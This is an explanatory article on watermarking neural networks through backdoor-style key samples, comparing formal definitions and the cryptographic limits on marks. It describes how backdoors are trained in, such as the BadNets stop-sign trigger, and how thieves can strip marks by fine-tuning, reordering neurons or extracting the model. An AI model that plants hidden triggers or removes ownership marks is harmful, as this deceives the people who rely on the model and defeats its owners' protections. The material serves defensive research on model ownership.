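# Formal requirements for model watermarks: changing a network's output only on key samples

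## What a model watermark is and how ownership is checked

A model watermark is a deliberate change to a neural network that lets the owner recognise copies of it. Usually, the owner picks a small secret set of inputs and trains the network to give prearranged answers that an unrelated network would be unlikely to give. On all other inputs, the network should behave as before. If the owner later suspects that an online service runs on a copy, they send it the secret inputs and count how many of the prearranged answers it returns. An exact copy returns all of them, while an unrelated network matches only a few by chance.

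Owners want such a mark because training a large network is expensive and copying one is nearly free. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe two cases in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. The same year, the team behind the model Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that they had derived it from another group's model without credit.

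A model's undisclosed origin does not prove that it was stolen. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor confirmed the origin of its new model only after users had spotted references to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), described an authorised commercial partnership. A watermark can establish which model a service uses, but checking whether the service had permission requires the contract.

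A model watermark identifies the network itself, unlike a watermark in the content a model generates. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), for example, describes the latter kind, a hidden pattern in word choices that lets the holder of a key estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text.

### Networks, training and access

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In an image classifier, the input is the list of pixel values and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The classifier's label for an image is the class with the highest probability. A change to the weights can change the function without changing the label. For example, if a picture's probabilities move from 0.62 for "ship" and 0.30 for "airplane"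 to 0.55 and 0.37, the function has changed but the label is still "ship".

A language model is a function too, but it works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it returns the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers. A fifty-token reply therefore takes fifty runs of the model, each depending on the tokens picked before it.

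To set the network's weights, the trainer takes many inputs with known correct answers, measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the difference. The trainer keeps some examples aside to test whether the network has learned anything general. Test accuracy is the share of these unseen examples on which the network's label matches the ground truth, the answer a competent person would give. Even a good network mislabels some inputs, so its output and the ground truth are separate standards, and a watermark can depart from either.

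Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on new data for a new purpose. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) contrasts the weeks of computation needed to train from scratch with the few hours needed to adapt an existing image model on a single graphics processor. Anyone who takes a network can therefore easily fine-tune it, which changes the weights that contain the watermark.

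How an owner can check for the watermark depends on their access to the model. An owner with white-box access can inspect all the weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read answers, typically through a web interface, and may see just the label. An owner who suspects a commercial service normally has only black-box access. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, points out that a mark detectable only in the weights is of little use against a thief who deploys the model behind such an interface. Checking ownership through inputs and answers alone is called black-box verification.

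### A backdoor put to use

Most query-based watermarks use backdoors, a technique that began as an attack. A backdoor is a response trained into a network for chosen inputs, while the network performs normally on the rest. Gu and his co-authors considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and checks only its accuracy on held-out examples. They built a classifier for American street signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a particular sticker on it. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The customer's check would miss the backdoor because none of the held-out images show the sticker.

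Gu and colleagues explain why this is possible by imagining two networks, one that classifies signs and one that detects only the sticker, with a final layer that lets the sticker detector override the sign classifier. An attacker who must deliver a network of a fixed design cannot add the second network, so the attacker has to find weights that make the single network do both tasks. Networks generally have more weights than their task needs, which leaves room for the second task.

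*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) uses a backdoor to help owners recognise copies of their models. A backdoor is dangerous when a stranger plants it because ordinary testing does not expose it, it responds reliably to the right input, and it is hard to remove without knowing the trigger. These properties are close to what an owner needs from a watermark. The sticker backdoor changes the network's answer on any stop sign, which is an open-ended family of pictures, while the paper's watermark uses a fixed list of individual images. This difference matters for everything that follows.

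Model watermarks are slightly older than this idea. In January 2017 Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, made what they called the first attempt to watermark a deep network. They adjusted the weights of one layer during training so that a secret calculation on them yields a chosen 256-bit string. Reading the string therefore requires access to the weights. In their best variant, the marked network had a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% for an unmarked one. Later that year Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, put the mark in the network's answers, so that an owner could read it through a web interface. Several query-based schemes followed in 2018, including those of Adi and his co-authors, of Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) in *Protecting Intellectual Property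 of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, and of Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) in *DeepSigns*, which has one version for each kind of access.

### One ownership check from start to finish

The running example is an experiment by Adi and colleagues in which a network classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as "automobile" and "ship". Of these, 10,000 serve as the test set. The three parties are the owner of the network, a suspected user, and a judge whom both trust to handle secrets.

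The owner begins with the original model, f, and collects 100 abstract images that show nothing belonging to any of the ten classes. The owner then draws a class at random for each image, such as "automobile" for one of the published examples. Each image is a key sample, the hundred together are the key set K, and the class drawn for an image x is its required output t(x). (Many papers call a key sample a "trigger" and the key set a "trigger set".) Training on the ordinary photographs and the key images together produces the watermarked model, f_w. Adi and his co-authors did this both by training a network from scratch and by continuing to train a finished one. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

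| Model | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: keys matched | CIFAR-100: test accuracy | CIFAR-100: keys matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 93.42% | 7% | 74.01% | 1% |
| Keys included from the start | 93.81% | 100% | 73.67% | 100% |
| Keys added to a finished network | 93.65% | 100% | 73.62% | 100% |

Before releasing the model, the owner has to fix the keys in a way that nobody can dispute later. The owner does this with a cryptographic commitment, which hides the keys until the owner reveals them and prevents the owner from changing them in the meantime. The owner publishes the commitment somewhere that records the date. Without this step, a dishonest accuser could send any hundred pictures to someone else's service, record the outputs, and claim that those had been the required outputs all along. *GENIE* (2024), a watermark for networks that predict links in graphs, has a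 different safeguard against dishonest accusers. The owner registers in advance and obtains the key data from the judge, which the paper compares to registering a patent.

Some months later the owner comes across a paid service that sorts pictures into the same ten classes, and accuses its operator. The owner opens the envelope for the judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, reduced the procedures of 16 published schemes to a common form, and for this example the judge's work comes to four checks:

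- The keys and required outputs are the ones in the envelope, and its date is earlier than that of any commitment the suspect has made for the disputed model.
- The required outputs are wrong by the ground truth. If they were right, every competent classifier would pass. An abstract picture has no right answer among the ten classes, so here any label will do.
- The owner's own model gives the required outputs.
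- The suspect's service gives them too.

For the last check, the judge sends the 100 images to the service as any customer would. Liu and colleagues note that the judge doesn't need access to the weights and the suspect doesn't need to know about the check. In *GENIE*, the suspect hands the model over to the judge, which assumes the judge has the power to demand it.

The judge now has a match rate, the share of keys on which the service gave the required output. An independent model, one trained for the same task without copying the owner's, should match about 10 of the 100 keys, because the owner drew each label at random from ten. The unmarked network in the experiment matched 7, while an unmodified copy of the owner's model matches all 100. The judge rules for the owner if the match rate is above a threshold fixed before the claim was made. *Robust Watermarking of Neural Network with Exponential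 Weighting* (Namba and Sakuma, 2019) sets the threshold close to 100% and lets the owner send only some of the keys, because an owner with many services to screen cannot send a long series of queries to each.

The gap between 7 and 100 makes an untouched copy easy to identify. Real disputes will be less clear, because the suspect may have fine-tuned the network, or used the owner's service to label many pictures and trained a new network on those labels. Either could lower the match rate. Lowering the threshold catches more of these copies but also raises the false-positive rate, the probability that an independent model passes the test.

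A favourable verdict also has limits at any threshold. It links the suspect's model to the owner's but doesn't show how the suspect got it. Boenisch observes that if every customer received the same marked network, the owner cannot tell which of them leaked it. The keys also can't be relied on again once they are revealed, since anyone who has seen them can retrain the network to answer them differently. Adi and his co-authors accept this limit where a trusted judge keeps the keys secret. For public checks, their simplest remedy is to train in several key sets and reveal one per dispute, though each additional set uses some of the network's spare capacity and too many would reduce its accuracy.

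### What the owner is asking for

The owner in this example wanted a network that differs from the original on 100 pictures and nowhere else. Le Merrer and colleagues described this ideal formally, requiring the marked model to give the same answer as the original on every input outside the key set. Ordinary software could do this easily by checking each picture against a list of 100 exceptions, returning the listed answer if there is a match, and running the original network otherwise. But someone who copies the network can leave the list behind. To be copied along with the network, the mark must be in the weights, which also produce the answers to every other picture.

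Le Merrer and his co-authors warned that retraining a network to relabel even a few arbitrary examples would noticeably harm its performance if the examples lay far from the decision frontier, the boundary between classes. The following year, Adi and his co-authors published test accuracies that showed no sign of such harm on CIFAR-10 and a drop of less than half a percentage point on CIFAR-100.

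Yet test accuracy measures only how many answers are correct, not which ones. On 10,000 test images, 93.42% means 658 errors and 93.65% means 635. The two networks could disagree on as few as 23 pictures if their errors mostly coincide, or on 1,293 if the errors don't overlap. Both cases fit the published figures, but only the first is close to what the owner wanted. The remaining question is whether anyone can change a network on its keys alone, and what the drawbacks would be.

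## Writing the requirement as a formula

Let f(x) be the original model's answer to an input x, and f_w(x) the watermarked model's answer. The owner's ideal is then:

- for every x in K, f_w(x) = t(x), where t(x) ≠ f(x);
- for every other x, f_w(x) = f(x).

In the running example, x can be any 32-by-32-pixel colour picture, the size the classifier accepts. K is the set of 100 abstract pictures, and t is the owner's list of labels for them, so t(x) is "automobile" for one of the published pictures. The condition t(x) ≠ f(x) means that the original network must give that picture a different label, such as "frog". The two networks must give the same label to every picture outside K, including photographs nobody has taken yet and pictures of pure noise. If f mislabels one of these pictures, for example by calling a ship "airplane", f_w must give it the same wrong label.

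The published experiment doesn't quite fit this formula, because the unmarked network matched the labels of 7 keys by chance, which violates t(x) ≠ f(x). To satisfy the formula, the owner would have to check each label against f(x) and draw a new one if they match.

The formula also doesn't specify whether f(x) is only the label or the whole list of probabilities. If it is the label, f_w may change the probabilities as long as the top class stays the same, whereas any change to the list of probabilities breaks the equality if f(x) is the whole list. *WGLE* (2025), a watermark for networks that work on graphs, gives the example of a drop in confidence from 95% to 85%, which doesn't affect accuracy. The drop does raise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class, from about 0.05 to 0.16. A customer who sends every picture below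 90% confidence to a human checker would notice the change, but one who reads only labels would not. Most published definitions use labels, and so does what follows unless it mentions probabilities.

### What the key answers must differ from

Published definitions keep the form of the ideal requirement but often compare outputs with the ground truth instead of the original model's outputs. The difference matters when the original network is wrong, for example when it labels a photograph of a ship "airplane". If the owner requires "airplane", the output is incorrect but unchanged from the original, whereas requiring "ship" changes the output to the correct label. Only a third label, such as "frog", differs from both the original output and the ground truth.

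Adi and colleagues compare the required label with the ground truth. In their notation, f is the ground truth, not the model, which they call M. They write T for the key set and T_L(x) for the required label. Their condition is T_L(x) ≠ f(x), so the required label must be wrong. If the ground truth is undefined, as it is for the abstract pictures, any label satisfies the condition. All 100 keys in the running example therefore pass, including the seven that fail the ideal.

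This choice is practical because a judge can see from a picture that a label is wrong without having the original model, and because an owner who trains the keys in from the start has no original model to compare with.

In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) also define a model watermark by labels that differ from the true class. Their own system alters a service's replies to a few queries, so that a copy trained on those replies also learns the mark. For this system, they instead require the altered reply to differ from the prediction of the owner's model. They call that prediction the correct one, which makes no difference when the model is right. But if the model mistakes a ship for an airplane, the altered reply could be "ship", the true class.

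*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines a watermark without reference to an original model. The marked model must have an error of at most ε (epsilon, a small tolerance) on ordinary inputs. On the keys, anyone relying on a copy must get more than 2ε of the answers wrong, while someone who trained a separate model can keep the error at or below 2ε. With ε at 7% and 100 keys, a copy must get at least 15 wrong, while an independent model can get 14 or fewer wrong. The definition needs no t(x) because it covers only tasks with two labels, so a wrong answer must be the other label.

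Two definitions have no such condition. Namba and Sakuma require only that the network give each key's label the highest probability and that its test accuracy stay close to the original's. Their own keys are training photographs that they relabeled, so in practice the answers do differ from the photographs' original labels. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, require a low error on the keys and a low rate of disagreement between the two models on a test set. Their keys are CIFAR-10 photographs with a small square in one corner, and the required answer is always class 0, "airplane". The formula allows a key to be a photograph of a real airplane, which a good network would label "airplane" with or without a watermark.

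At the opposite extreme, Le Merrer and colleagues require every other model, whatever its origin, to differ from the marked one on at least one key. This includes the original, but also a copy with slightly altered weights, which they want to keep giving all the required answers. They point out the conflict and settle for counting the keys on which two models differ, which should be few for an altered copy and many for an unrelated model. Their method also reverses the usual choice of answers by requiring the correct ones. The keys are slightly altered pictures near the boundary between classes, and the original gets about half of them wrong, so t(x) ≠ f(x) holds for only that half.

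The closest match to the ideal comes from work on backdoors. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) call f*, a modified version of the original function f, valid if the probability that f*(x) ≠ f(x) is at most ε for an x drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) at the trigger x*. Because these functions have only two possible outputs, the second condition determines what f* must return at the trigger. For a ten-class network, the requirement must also specify t(x). For functions that return numbers, they suggest limiting the average squared difference to ε and requiring a difference of at least 1 at the trigger.

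| Definition | Key answers must differ from | What "unchanged" means | Over which inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal formula | The original model's answer | Same answer | Every input outside K |
| Le Merrer and colleagues | Every other model's answer, on at least one key | Same label | Every input outside K |
| Christiano and colleagues (backdoors) | The original function's answer | Disagreement of at most ε | Random ordinary inputs |
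| Huang and colleagues | No condition | Disagreement below a small constant | A test set |
| Adi and colleagues | The ground truth | Error of at most ε; accuracy about equal | Inputs that have a true label |
| Szyller and colleagues (general definition) | The ground truth | Approximates the ground truth | Every input outside K |
| Namba and Sakuma | No condition | Test accuracy close to the original's | A test set |
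| Głuch and colleagues | The ground truth, on more than 2ε of the keys | Error of at most ε | Random ordinary inputs |

The last column can matter as much as the others. Adi and colleagues measure accuracy only on inputs that have a true label, so a marked network could start labelling every abstract picture "automobile" and still satisfy their accuracy condition. Each such change on a picture outside K would violate the ideal formula.

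### Four strengths of "unchanged"

The definitions in the table, together with older ones from cryptography, give "unchanged" four different strengths. From strictest to loosest:

- Identical everywhere: f_w(x) = f(x) for every input outside K.
- Identical except with negligible probability: a randomly drawn input almost never reveals a difference.
- High agreement: the two models disagree on at most a stated share of ordinary inputs, such as 1%.
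- Equal accuracy: the two models get the same share of inputs right, though perhaps different ones.

The two strictest standards come from research on marking cryptographic programs. Goyal, Kim and colleagues recount in *Watermarking Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives* that researchers first considered marked programs that behave identically to the original on every input. Barak and others showed that this is impossible under a cryptographic assumption. Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2015), in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, then obtained secure marks by letting the program differ on a negligible share of inputs.

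In the cryptographic sense used here, a probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power as n grows, where n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the scheme's secret keys. The term therefore describes a family of programs of increasing size, but a single trained classifier has no n to increase. Its owner can run it on many pictures and put an upper limit on the share of disagreements. Such a test can show at most that agreement is high, not that the share of disagreements is negligible.

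High agreement limits the change in accuracy. If one model is right about a picture and the other is wrong, they gave different labels, so two models that disagree on 1% of pictures can differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point. Similar accuracy does not imply high agreement, because two models can disagree often and still be right equally often.

Goyal and colleagues give an example in which the choice of standard determines whether marking has changed a program. A signing program takes a message and returns a digital signature, a string that others can check with a public key. Suppose each signature comes with an extra field that the checker ignores. The unmarked program leaves the field blank, and the marked program writes the owner's mark in it. The two programs then give different outputs on every message, so the marked program has changed entirely by the standard of agreement,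 but it is unchanged by the standard of usefulness because every signature remains valid.

The example also shows that what counts as a copy depends on the same standard. A thief can strip the mark by leaving the field blank again, and the resulting program differs from the marked one on nearly all inputs. Earlier definitions protected the mark only against programs that behave like the marked one on many inputs, so this scheme counted as secure even though it was easy to defeat. Goyal and colleagues require the mark to survive in any program that still produces valid signatures, and they judge the marked program's own usefulness by the same looser standard.

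For a classifier, the counterpart of usefulness is accuracy. This is a sensible standard for thieves, who want a network that works and don't care whether it repeats the original's mistakes, but a weak one for the owner's customers, who may have built software that relies on the original's answers.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

The test accuracies in the running example were consistent with anything from 23 to 1,293 disagreements. The range is no narrower when the accuracies are exactly equal. Two models that are each right on 93% of pictures can disagree on anything from 0 to 14% of them, depending on how much their errors overlap. They can't disagree on more, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. The two models could also fail on the same 7% of pictures but give each a different wrong label. They would then disagree on 7% of pictures despite getting the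 same ones right, so counting right and wrong answers would not reveal the disagreement.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, measured where real networks fall in this range. They trained pairs of networks of the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training examples. On CIFAR-10 and two other collections, the networks in a pair disagreed at a rate close to their test error, at most about a quarter below it. Two networks with 93% accuracy would therefore disagree on roughly 5% to 7% of pictures even without a watermark.

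An owner who trains the keys in from the start should expect a similar rate of disagreement. The network could match an unmarked one in accuracy and still label one picture in 15 or 20 differently, which would exceed a 1% tolerance even if the keys had no effect. An agreement requirement therefore only makes sense for an owner who modifies a finished network.

Even then, accuracy is poor evidence that behaviour hasn't changed. Compressing a language model, for instance by storing each weight with fewer digits, is also meant to leave a finished network's behaviour unchanged. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression could leave accuracy nearly unchanged while turning many right answers into wrong ones and a similar number of wrong answers into right ones. They call these changes flips, and recommend reporting the share of flips along with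 the KL divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its baseline. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 the models got different questions right. Singh also compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems, using five random samples of the data that guide the compression. On average the versions scored 74.28% and 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points. From the first version to the second, 9.12% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% from wrong to right, so the versions differed in correctness on 17.66% of the problems. Singh chose this pair as a clear illustration and notes that it is the most extreme of eight. Compression may also disturb a model more than watermarking it with a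 hundred extra training examples would. But whatever altered the weights, newly right answers offset newly wrong ones in the accuracy score.

Huang and colleagues mix up the two standards in their definition. Their formula limits disagreement, but they introduce it as a condition on the models' ability to generalise, and they report accuracy in their experiments. Both models are about 79% accurate, so they could still disagree on as many as 41 or 42% of inputs, and the reported figures can't establish that the formula holds. The formula also caps disagreement at a small constant without giving its value. Compression research has the same gap. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none came with a numerical margin fixed in advance.

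### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

Adi and colleagues state their conditions formally in terms of three algorithms, which the owner uses to make the keys, mark the model and check a suspect model.

KeyGen samples the key pictures and their labels and commits separately to each picture and each label, so 100 keys require 200 commitments. It returns a marking key, mk, and a verification key, vk. The owner keeps mk secret, since it contains the pictures, the labels and the random strings that open the commitments. The owner publishes vk, which is the list of commitments.

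Mark takes a model and mk and returns a model trained to give the key answers. It may continue training the given model, or train a new one and use the given model only to set the target accuracy.

Verify takes mk, vk and a suspect model, and repeats the judge's checks on the commitments and the ground truth. It returns 1, meaning a match, only if those checks succeed and the model gives the required label on all but a fraction ε of the keys. Otherwise it returns 0. With ε at 7%, the model must give the required label on at least 93 of 100 keys.

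The three must work together: for a model that the owner marked honestly, Verify has to return 1 with certainty. Adi and colleagues call this correctness, and add four further requirements:

- Functionality-preserving: the marked model is about as accurate as the unmarked one.
- Non-trivial ownership: someone who knows the algorithms can't prepare keys in advance that will match a model they have never seen.
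- Unremovability: someone who has the marked model and vk can't efficiently turn it into a model of similar accuracy that fails Verify.
- Unforgeability: someone who has vk but not mk can't convince others that the model is theirs.

"Functionality-preserving" thus means equal accuracy here, the loosest of the four standards, although the name suggests something stricter. Verify also doesn't take the original model as input, so a verdict of 1 confirms the answers on the keys but doesn't show whether f_w agrees with f elsewhere. An owner who promises customers unchanged behaviour has to establish that separately.

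*DeepTracer* (2025) keeps the same three algorithms and correctness condition, and adds a requirement called uniqueness, under which Verify must almost never return 1 for an unmarked model, or for the marked model when the keys are made from a different trigger pattern.

### Why a few keys barely affect the average

Adi and colleagues prove that a marked model keeps its accuracy, even though it deliberately gives wrong answers on the keys, by counting its possible errors. Let |D| be the number of possible inputs and n the number of keys. Suppose the model errs on at most a share ε of the inputs outside the key set and, at worst, on every key. It then makes at most ε(|D| − n) + n errors. Dividing by |D| gives an error rate of at most ε + n/|D|.

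The extra term is tiny because |D| is enormous. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of 1,024 pixels, and each number has 256 possible levels, which allows about 10^7398 different pictures. Nearly all of them are noise with no true label, and strictly the average should cover only pictures that have one, but there are still a great many of those. Shifting any selection of the 3,072 numbers in one photograph of a ship by a single level yields more than 10^924 pictures that all look like the same ship. A hundred keys among that many inputs have no measurable effect on the average. In the running example, the keys have no effect at all, because they are abstract pictures with no true label and so are not part of the accuracy calculation.

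Agreement is similar, but it depends more on how likely each input is than on how many inputs there are. A network that met the ideal formula would disagree with the original only on K, so its disagreement rate would equal the probability that an ordinary user's query is a key. Christiano and colleagues use the simplest case in one of their proofs, where they change a function on one of d equally likely inputs, giving a disagreement rate of 1/d. The change affects a tenth of queries when d is ten, but only one in a million when d is a million. An owner therefore does better with keys that users are unlikely to send. If the keys are all pictures with a certain square in the corner, the rate depends on how often such squares appear in ordinary pictures.

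The bound ε + n/|D| covers only errors on the keys. The ε for all other inputs is part of Adi and colleagues' definition of a backdooring algorithm, and their theorem assumes that such an algorithm exists. Measurement is needed to tell whether a particular round of training preserves the network's other answers. Even a small average change can be concentrated in one class. For example, 1% disagreement on the CIFAR-10 test set is 100 pictures, and if all of them are ships, the watermark has changed the answer for one ship in ten.

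## Why the outputs on the keys must differ from the original

An owner could avoid all unwanted changes by also leaving the outputs on the keys unchanged, so that the watermarked model gives the same output as the original on every input. Whether such a model can still carry a mark depends on what the judge can see and which models the judge has to tell apart.

### Checking through queries alone

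Suppose that f_w(x) = f(x) for every x, and that a judge queries one of the two models through a web interface without knowing which it is. The judge chooses the first query before seeing any output, so the query and its output are the same for either model. Each later query can depend only on earlier outputs, so the rest of the exchange is the same too. Choosing queries at random doesn't help, because any given series of coin flips leads to the same exchange with either model. The judge therefore identifies f as watermarked exactly as often as f_w, so a procedure that recognises the watermarked model 99% of the time also mistakes the original for it 99% of the time.

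The outputs of the watermarked model f_w on the keys must differ from the original's in the form the judge receives. If the service returns probabilities, f_w can keep every label and carry the mark in slightly altered probabilities, which a judge can test for. If a language model samples its replies, the two models' outputs count as equal when both models give every possible reply the same probability, and the judge then accepts both models equally often.

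To tell the watermarked model from the original, the judge has to query an input on which their outputs differ, and has to know such an input in advance. If the models differ on a share ε of ordinary inputs, q random queries find a difference with probability at most qε. When ε is one in a million, a thousand random queries find one with probability at most one in a thousand. An owner who has the list of keys needs only one query, while a thief without it has to search at random.

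This argument concerns only f and f_w, not independent models. If the owners never release f, they only have to distinguish their network from other people's, and f may already be distinctive enough for that. They need t(x) ≠ f(x) when the unmarked original might also be in circulation, for example because an employee leaked it before the marking or because they started from a model that anyone can download.

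### Checking with the code in hand

A judge who can read the program has more evidence, because different code can compute the same function. For example, each layer of a neural network consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the numbers in the previous layer. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10^158 possible orders, so an owner could give every customer a differently ordered copy without changing any answers.

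A thief can remove the mark by sorting the neurons, for instance by the size of their first weight, which turns all the customers' copies into the same network.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, showed that a more general tool, an obfuscator, would remove every mark that leaves the function exactly unchanged. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. Ideally, the rewritten program would reveal nothing beyond what could be learned by querying it, but Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. They therefore proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and compute the same function, no efficient procedure should tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

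With unlimited computing time, such an obfuscator could go through all programs of the given length in dictionary order and return the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent programs of that length would then produce identical results, just as the sorted networks do. This search is too slow to be practical, so the argument relies on the assumption that an efficient obfuscator also exists.

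Let P be the original program, M a marked program that computes exactly the same function, and P′ a copy of P padded with idle code to the length of M. The argument then has four steps:

1. The thief obfuscates M. The result still computes the same function, so it is as useful as before.
2. Since P′ and M have the same length and function, no efficient procedure can tell obfuscated M from obfuscated P′.
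3. The owner's detection procedure is efficient, and it must report almost every unmarked program as unmarked. It therefore almost always reports obfuscated P′ as unmarked.
4. It must then almost always report obfuscated M as unmarked too, because otherwise it would tell apart two programs that no efficient procedure can distinguish.

The thief doesn't need P or P′, which appear only in the proof, and doesn't need to know how the mark works. The result holds even under the very weak security standard used by Barak and colleagues, which requires only that every thief fail some of the time.

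The assumption still stood in July 2026, when Vitalik (2026) described recent breakthroughs in feasibility in *Obfuscation (Part II)*. It should be checked again, however, because Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, reports that Anthropic has since found an algorithm that could in theory solve some newer cryptographic puzzles. Nobody can run such an obfuscator yet. Vitalik estimates that the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, and considers even a much faster design infeasible today. The argument therefore means that no owner can prove an exactly function-preserving mark safe, but thieves can't yet use it to remove one.

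Barak and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on this assumption. They constructed programs whose source code anyone can recover from any equivalent program, though not from queries. A thief with a marked version of such a program can recover the unmarked original, so no efficient scheme can protect every program of this kind while leaving its function exactly unchanged. These programs are contrived, so this result doesn't rule out a scheme for image classifiers alone. The obfuscation argument is broader because it applies to any program, including a network.

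### Hiding a small change

The proof fails if the marked program may differ from the original even slightly, because an indistinguishability obfuscator guarantees nothing about programs that compute different functions. Barak and colleagues therefore suggested changing the program's output at one random input and then obfuscating the program to hide the change. Obfuscation would then protect the mark, although it removes marks that leave the program's function unchanged.

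Cohen and colleagues applied this idea to pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into a string that looks random to anyone without the key. Nishimaki's *Equipping Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives with Watermarking* describes a use they proposed, a car lock that opens only for a phone that can compute the function. A mark in the phone's program identifies the car's owner, and a thief who copies the program can't remove the mark without losing the ability to open the car.

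In outline, the marking works as follows:

- The owner picks several random test inputs and keeps them secret.
- To mark a program, the owner runs it on the test inputs and uses the answers to compute a marked point, x\*, and a new output for it, y\*.
- The marked program returns y\* at x\* and the original output everywhere else. Obfuscation hides x\* in the code.
- To check a suspect program, the owner runs it on the test inputs, computes x\* and y\* from its answers, and tests whether it returns y\* at x\*.

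Because x\* depends on the program's own answers, every program has a different marked point, and the owner doesn't need to keep a list. The new output must look like any other output, or a thief could add a filter that blocks it.

A thief who can't locate these inputs has to choose blindly where to corrupt the program. Suppose the owner relies on ten test inputs and one marked point, and the thief corrupts the program on 1% of inputs. All eleven survive with probability 0.99^11, or about 90%. Cohen and colleagues prove a much stronger guarantee for the full scheme. Assuming indistinguishability obfuscation, a thief who removes the mark can't keep a program that is right on even a small fraction of inputs. Anyone can detect the mark with a public key, but adding one requires a secret key.

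A marked program can be "almost unchanged" in two senses. Strong approximate correctness means that, for every individual input, the marking procedure has only a negligible chance of changing the output. Weak approximate correctness means that the marked program agrees with the original on a randomly drawn input, except with negligible probability. An owner who always changes the answer to the same abstract picture meets only the weak standard, because that picture's answer changes every time, while one who picks the picture at random from all possible pictures meets both. The strong standard is better for a customer who depends on one particular input.

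### Functions that a thief can learn

Cohen and colleagues also found that nobody can watermark a function that others can efficiently learn from queries, even if the marked program may differ slightly from the original.

For example, suppose a program multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant. A thief with a marked copy can run it on 3,073 well-chosen inputs, solve for the weights and the constant, and write a new program. Unless one of those inputs is the marked one, the copy gives the same answers as the original, so the thief writes the same program as someone who had queried the unmarked original. The detection procedure therefore has to report the new program as unmarked.

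Because networks are themselves learned from examples, this result exposes a weakness in watermarking them, though it doesn't rule watermarking out. A thief can query the marked network with many ordinary pictures and train a new network on its outputs. The new network can be good enough for the thief's purposes without reproducing the mark on inputs the thief never queried.

But the theorem concerns functions that someone can reproduce almost perfectly, whereas training usually gives only an approximation. Even the paired networks of Jiang and colleagues, which had the same design and training pictures, disagreed with each other almost as often as they made errors. That may satisfy a thief who only wants good answers, but not one who needs the original's exact behaviour.

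The theorem also assumes that the thief can run any efficient procedure, however much computation it takes in practice. Yao, Song and Jin, in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, assume that the thief has limited computing power, since anyone with enough of it could train a network from scratch instead of stealing one. This assumption is reasonable for many thieves, but it is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

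*DAWN*, by Szyller and colleagues, gets around the limit a different way. It puts the altered answers where the thief will learn from them, but honest customers may also receive some of them.

Nishimaki also requires, for both learnable and unlearnable functions, that the thief be unable to guess the original program. A company that marks a model it downloaded from a public site can't meet this condition, because the thief can download the unmarked model too.

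### Ruling out independent models

A key x whose required output t(x) differs from the original model's output f(x) can still be useless as evidence of copying. If the original labels a photograph of a ship "airplane" and the owner requires the watermarked model to label it "ship", that output distinguishes the watermarked model from the original, but most other good classifiers will also label the photograph "ship".

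Suppose the owner makes 100 keys this way, drawing them at random from the pictures that a 93%-accurate original gets wrong. The original matches none of the keys, and the watermarked model matches all of them. A competitor then independently trains a network with 99% accuracy. The original errs on 7 pictures in 100 and the competitor's network on only 1, so the competitor's network must be right on at least 6 of those 7. On average it will match at least about 86 of the 100 keys, and the more accurate it is, the more it will look like a copy.

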